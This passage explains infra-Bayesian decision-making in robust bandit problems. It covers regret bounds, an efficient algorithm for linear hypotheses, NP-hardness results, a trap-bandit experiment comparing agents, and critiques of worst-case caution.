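The agent can also combine hypotheses, either by weighting and averaging them, as a Bayesian would, or by putting them into one unweighted set and judging each policy by the hypothesis under which it does worst. A designer has to decide which uncertainties to treat in which way, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of prior.

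### Learning hypotheses made of equations

Kosoy's thesis gives an algorithm for a class of problems in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that constrain the average outcome of each action. An example is the city where beach trips and cinema trips add up to a fixed average. The agent knows the form of the equations but not the numbers in them.

The algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of the hypotheses it hasn't yet ruled out. It finds the one with the highest worst-case value and plays that hypothesis's best action repeatedly, until the average outcome is precise enough to shorten the list substantially. It then discards every hypothesis whose equations the average violates by more than chance could explain, and starts again. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about what Nature will do within it. Over T rounds its regret is at most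 of order

$$\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt{T}+D_Z^2\,C,$$

ignoring logarithms. $D_Z$ is the number of unknown parameters, $D_W$ the number of equations and C the range of the rewards. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the parameters. S is the sine of an angle, and is small when the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes. A tiny error in the equations can then make a big difference to what Nature may do. Kosoy proves that a bound of this kind can't do without R or S. If the best action is separated from the others by a gap, in a suitable sense, the regret grows only logarithmically with T.

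The restriction to equations is a serious limitation because "at least 5 percent" is an inequality. Kosoy describes a family of problems that approaches inequalities as S shrinks to zero. In D dimensions, regret on these problems is at least of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With 101 dimensions this is $T^{0.98}$, so halving the average regret per round takes about $2^{50}$ times as many rounds. The agent in the running example avoids this slow learning only because it has three actions and can use Exp3.

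### How much the agent can lose without noticing

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) look for a general test of whether an agent can learn a list of partial hypotheses. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, a quantity from the theory of ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning.

The idea is that each action should either earn a good reward or reveal something. Let $\bar M$ be the agent's current forecast of the outcome of each action. The agent picks probabilities p over its actions. Some hypotheses would look much like the forecast on the data that p generates, and the coefficient measures how far the agent could fall short if one of them were true:

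$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\bigl[V_h-v_{\bar M}(a)\bigr]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\bigl[D^2\bigl(\bar M(a)\to h(a)\bigr)\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\Bigr\}.$$

The weights μ on hypotheses add up to at most 1. They soften the cutoff, so a hypothesis whose average squared distance is 2ε² still counts, at half weight. D measures how far the forecast is from the nearest distribution that h permits. It uses the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. D is measured only from the forecast to h, so it is zero whenever h permits the forecast distribution, even if h also permits many others.

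Let $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ be the largest value of the coefficient over all forecasts. If the agent always picks the p that solves this problem, its regret satisfies

$$R_T\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where β limits the total error of the forecasts, α limits how much they overestimate the reward, and δ is a small probability of failure. Regret is of order √T if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, and $T^{3/4}$ if it shrinks like √ε, setting aside the forecasting errors. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of T smaller than T itself.

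The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. This limits how often the forecasts can stray outside a true hypothesis, because that hypothesis's bettor would profit if they did so too often. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is only about 12.2, regardless of how many rounds the agent plays.

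Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an action yields at least 0.7, the action really yields 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high every time. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever forecasts are too optimistic, which keeps α at order √T.

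Their framework also covers robust reinforcement learning, where each state and action has a credal set of possible next states and rewards. An "action" in the formula is then a policy for a whole episode. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, and with rewards scaled so that an episode's expected total can stay at or below 1, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

again ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$ but depended less on the number of states. With five states and two actions, the new bound becomes the smaller one after about 156,000 episodes, if constants and logarithms are ignored and both bounds use the same scale for rewards.

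Regret measured against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length in such problems. The lower benchmark avoids this, but the algorithm isn't efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret in this setting.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm with √T regret for a class of robust bandits with infinitely many actions. The action x and the outcome y are points in two balls, each of any fixed dimension. The reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy

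$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

for some matrices B and C and a vector d that the agent doesn't know.

Their first, simpler algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds. It writes each action and average outcome as one vector, w = (1, x, y). The true equations confine w to a flat subspace, and the agent approximates the part of this subspace that it has seen by an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid starts out so small that it contains no such vector. In each block the agent does the following:

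1. For every action, it finds the average outcomes that lie inside the ellipsoid and treats only these as possible.
2. If some action has no possible outcomes, it picks that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest worst-case reward over the possible outcomes.
3. It plays this action n times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the resulting vector lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it. If not, it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

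Suppose the city's residents have always divided their trips evenly between beach and cinema. The agent then treats only roughly even splits as possible. It doesn't consider that everyone might go to the beach, but this is harmless as long as that doesn't happen. If it does happen, the average falls outside the ellipsoid, and the agent learns from it.

Such surprises are rare, because each one increases the volume of the ellipsoid by a constant factor and the volume has a limit. For fixed dimensions, the number of surprises is at most of order log n, and each costs at most n times the range of rewards. In every other block, the average reward is within about 1/√n of the benchmark, which is the size of the noise in an average of n outcomes. The total regret is therefore about

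$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

and a block length of $T^{2/3}$ makes this of order $T^{2/3}$.

The algorithm wastes time by finishing every block, even when the first few outcomes already show that something is wrong. The improved version can stop at any round. It also drops the sharp distinction between possible and impossible outcomes. Let V be the matrix that defines the ellipsoid and $p_V(x,y)=w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w$, which is larger for vectors further outside it. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

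$$\min_{y}\bigl[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p_V(x,y)\bigr],$$

where r is the reward. Unfamiliar outcomes can now lower an action's score, but a penalty makes them count for less. The agent recalculates the average $\bar y$ after every round and ends the block as soon as $n\,p_V(x,\bar y)$ reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds so far in the block.

Each block then adds about λ to the regret, plus about 1/λ for every round it lasts. The number of blocks again grows logarithmically. With two-dimensional actions and outcomes, there are at most 63 completed blocks in 10,000 rounds and 96 in a million. The total regret is about λ log T + T/λ. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is of order √T when λ = √T, and no algorithm can do better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak had proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their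 notes, found the improvement to √T.

To choose an action, the agent has to maximise a minimum over infinitely many outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak turn the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves one quadratic problem with six constraints, however many dimensions there are. An existing algorithm solves such problems to any desired precision in polynomial time.

### Where efficiency ends

Small changes to the problem can make it NP-hard. If an efficient learner existed for any variant marked NP-hard below, every problem in the class NP would have an efficient algorithm, possibly a randomised one:

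| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex, as probabilities over a finite set do | NP-hard |
| Actions form a cube or another polytope | NP-hard |
| The matrix C depends linearly on the action | NP-hard |
| Actions form a simplex | Efficient, by running Exp3 on the corners |

Suppose the agent's possible actions form a cube, so that it sets n dials, each between −1 and 1. The settings determine how far Nature can lower the reward, and the agent wants to limit this as much as possible. Kosoy and Pathak arrange the equations so that the best settings divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding such a division is a standard NP-hard problem. The agent faces this difficulty even if it knows the true hypothesis, so the hard part here is planning.

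Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Suppose each hypothesis specifies a group of k points, and the best action is to name that group, so an agent that knows the hypothesis also knows the best action. But Nature can respond to every action by showing the same network, which is consistent with any group of k points that are all linked to one another. To keep its regret low, the agent has to find such a group, which is also NP-hard.

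The result in the first row of the table is the most damaging, because most simple problems have a finite set of outcomes. But the hardness results are about the worst problems of each kind, and an agent with few actions can still use Exp3.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026 and compared it with Bayesian agents. When every credal set held a single distribution, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

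One of the paper's tests has two arms that pay 1 or 0. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It beats Bayesian agents that are certain of a particular pair of probabilities. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it also chooses the second arm, as the paper acknowledges. The test therefore shows that a bad prior can do harm, but it doesn't show that credal sets do better than a sensible prior.

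In the trap bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. A safe world doesn't have this risk. The Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents both have an ordinary prior over which arm is better. The Bayesian also has a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian puts safe and risky worlds into one set without assigning them probabilities.

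| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risky | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull. A pull of the trapped arm then earns 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the trapped arm once. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls it about 64 times in the median run, probably because only a catastrophe is strong evidence against it. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent plays the worse arm on 99 pulls, each of which earns 0.4 less on average than the better arm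 would.

With the same numbers, a Bayesian that knows which arm is better should avoid that arm if the probability that the world is risky is above 4 percent, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. So the infra-Bayesian agent behaves much like a Bayesian with any prior above 4 percent. The Bayesian that failed had a prior of 1 percent, although 99 percent of worlds were risky. With the credal set, the agent avoided this mistake without anyone having to estimate the risk, but it also played safe when risky worlds were rare enough for the gamble to have the higher expected value.

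The same paper tests Newcomb's problem. An open box contains 1, and a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. The infra-Bayesian agent takes only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent, which is optimal. It knows the payoffs and the accuracy in advance and compares whole policies. A Bayesian agent that did the same would make the same choice, so worst-case reasoning does not explain the result.

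### Is the worst case too cautious?

An agent that always prepares for the worst will miss good opportunities. In the trap bandit, for example, the agent's loss in safe worlds grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

Appel and Kosoy reply that several hypotheses on a list can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees, so it prepares only for the worst that this hypothesis allows. Suppose the list for the running example contains "at least 0 percent", "at least 10 percent" and so on up to 90. If s₁ has a chance of 50 percent at every stage, the first six are true. The most favourable of the six, "at least 50 percent", guarantees 50.5, so the agent must average about 50.5.

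The agent in the trap bandit didn't have to learn this way, because its designers put safe and risky worlds into a single set. If they were separate hypotheses, an agent with low regret on both would have to find out which was true. It would need about 300 pulls of the better arm to be 95 percent sure of triggering a trap if there was one. In a risky world it would lose about 900 on average, since it could stop at the first catastrophe. In a safe world it would gain 0.4 on every later pull. The test isn't worth making over 100 pulls, but it gains up to 400,000 over a million. If a single catastrophe would be fatal, the designers should keep the two worlds in one set and forgo the possible gain.

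The reply has a gap, however, because a hypothesis is true only if Nature stays within it in every round. If the states alternate between s₁ and s₂, the chance of s₁ is zero in every second round, so "at least 0 percent" is the only true hypothesis on the list. The guarantee is then 6, although c averages 50.5. Exp3's guarantee of low ordinary regret is much better here. A designer could add hypotheses about pairs of rounds, but would first have to think of them.

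### Does the list contain a true hypothesis?

A critic can also object that partial hypotheses don't solve the original problem, because the theorems still require one of them to be true and a false partial hypothesis is no better than a false complete one.

The requirement is much weaker than before, though. A designer can add the hypothesis "anything may happen", which is always true, to any finite list, so the guarantee never falls below the safety level. Adding more true hypotheses can only raise the guarantee. The agent also no longer has to model things more complicated than itself. To cooperate with the opponent in the ten-stage example, it needs to know how that opponent treats cooperators, not how it thinks. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can use exact probabilities for furniture, which it predicts fairly well, and a broad credal set for people, whom it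 can hardly predict at all.

A hypothesis may still need a lot of detail to be useful. If the robot's reward depends mainly on what people do, a hypothesis that doesn't specify how they behave guarantees very little reward. To raise the guarantee, the designer has to describe people more precisely, which makes the description more likely to be false.

Another difficulty is that Kosoy's equations require the average number of leisure trips to be exactly the same in every round, whereas in a real city it would at best stay within some range. Appel and Kosoy's general framework can handle this by widening each credal set slightly, so that a hypothesis that is nearly right becomes true. This weakens the guarantee a little and rules out the efficient algorithm, which needs exact equations and round sets of actions and outcomes. The experiments so far involve only two arms and a handful of hypotheses.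 Nobody has yet shown, for a realistic environment, that a list of hypotheses short enough to learn from includes a true one specific enough to be useful.
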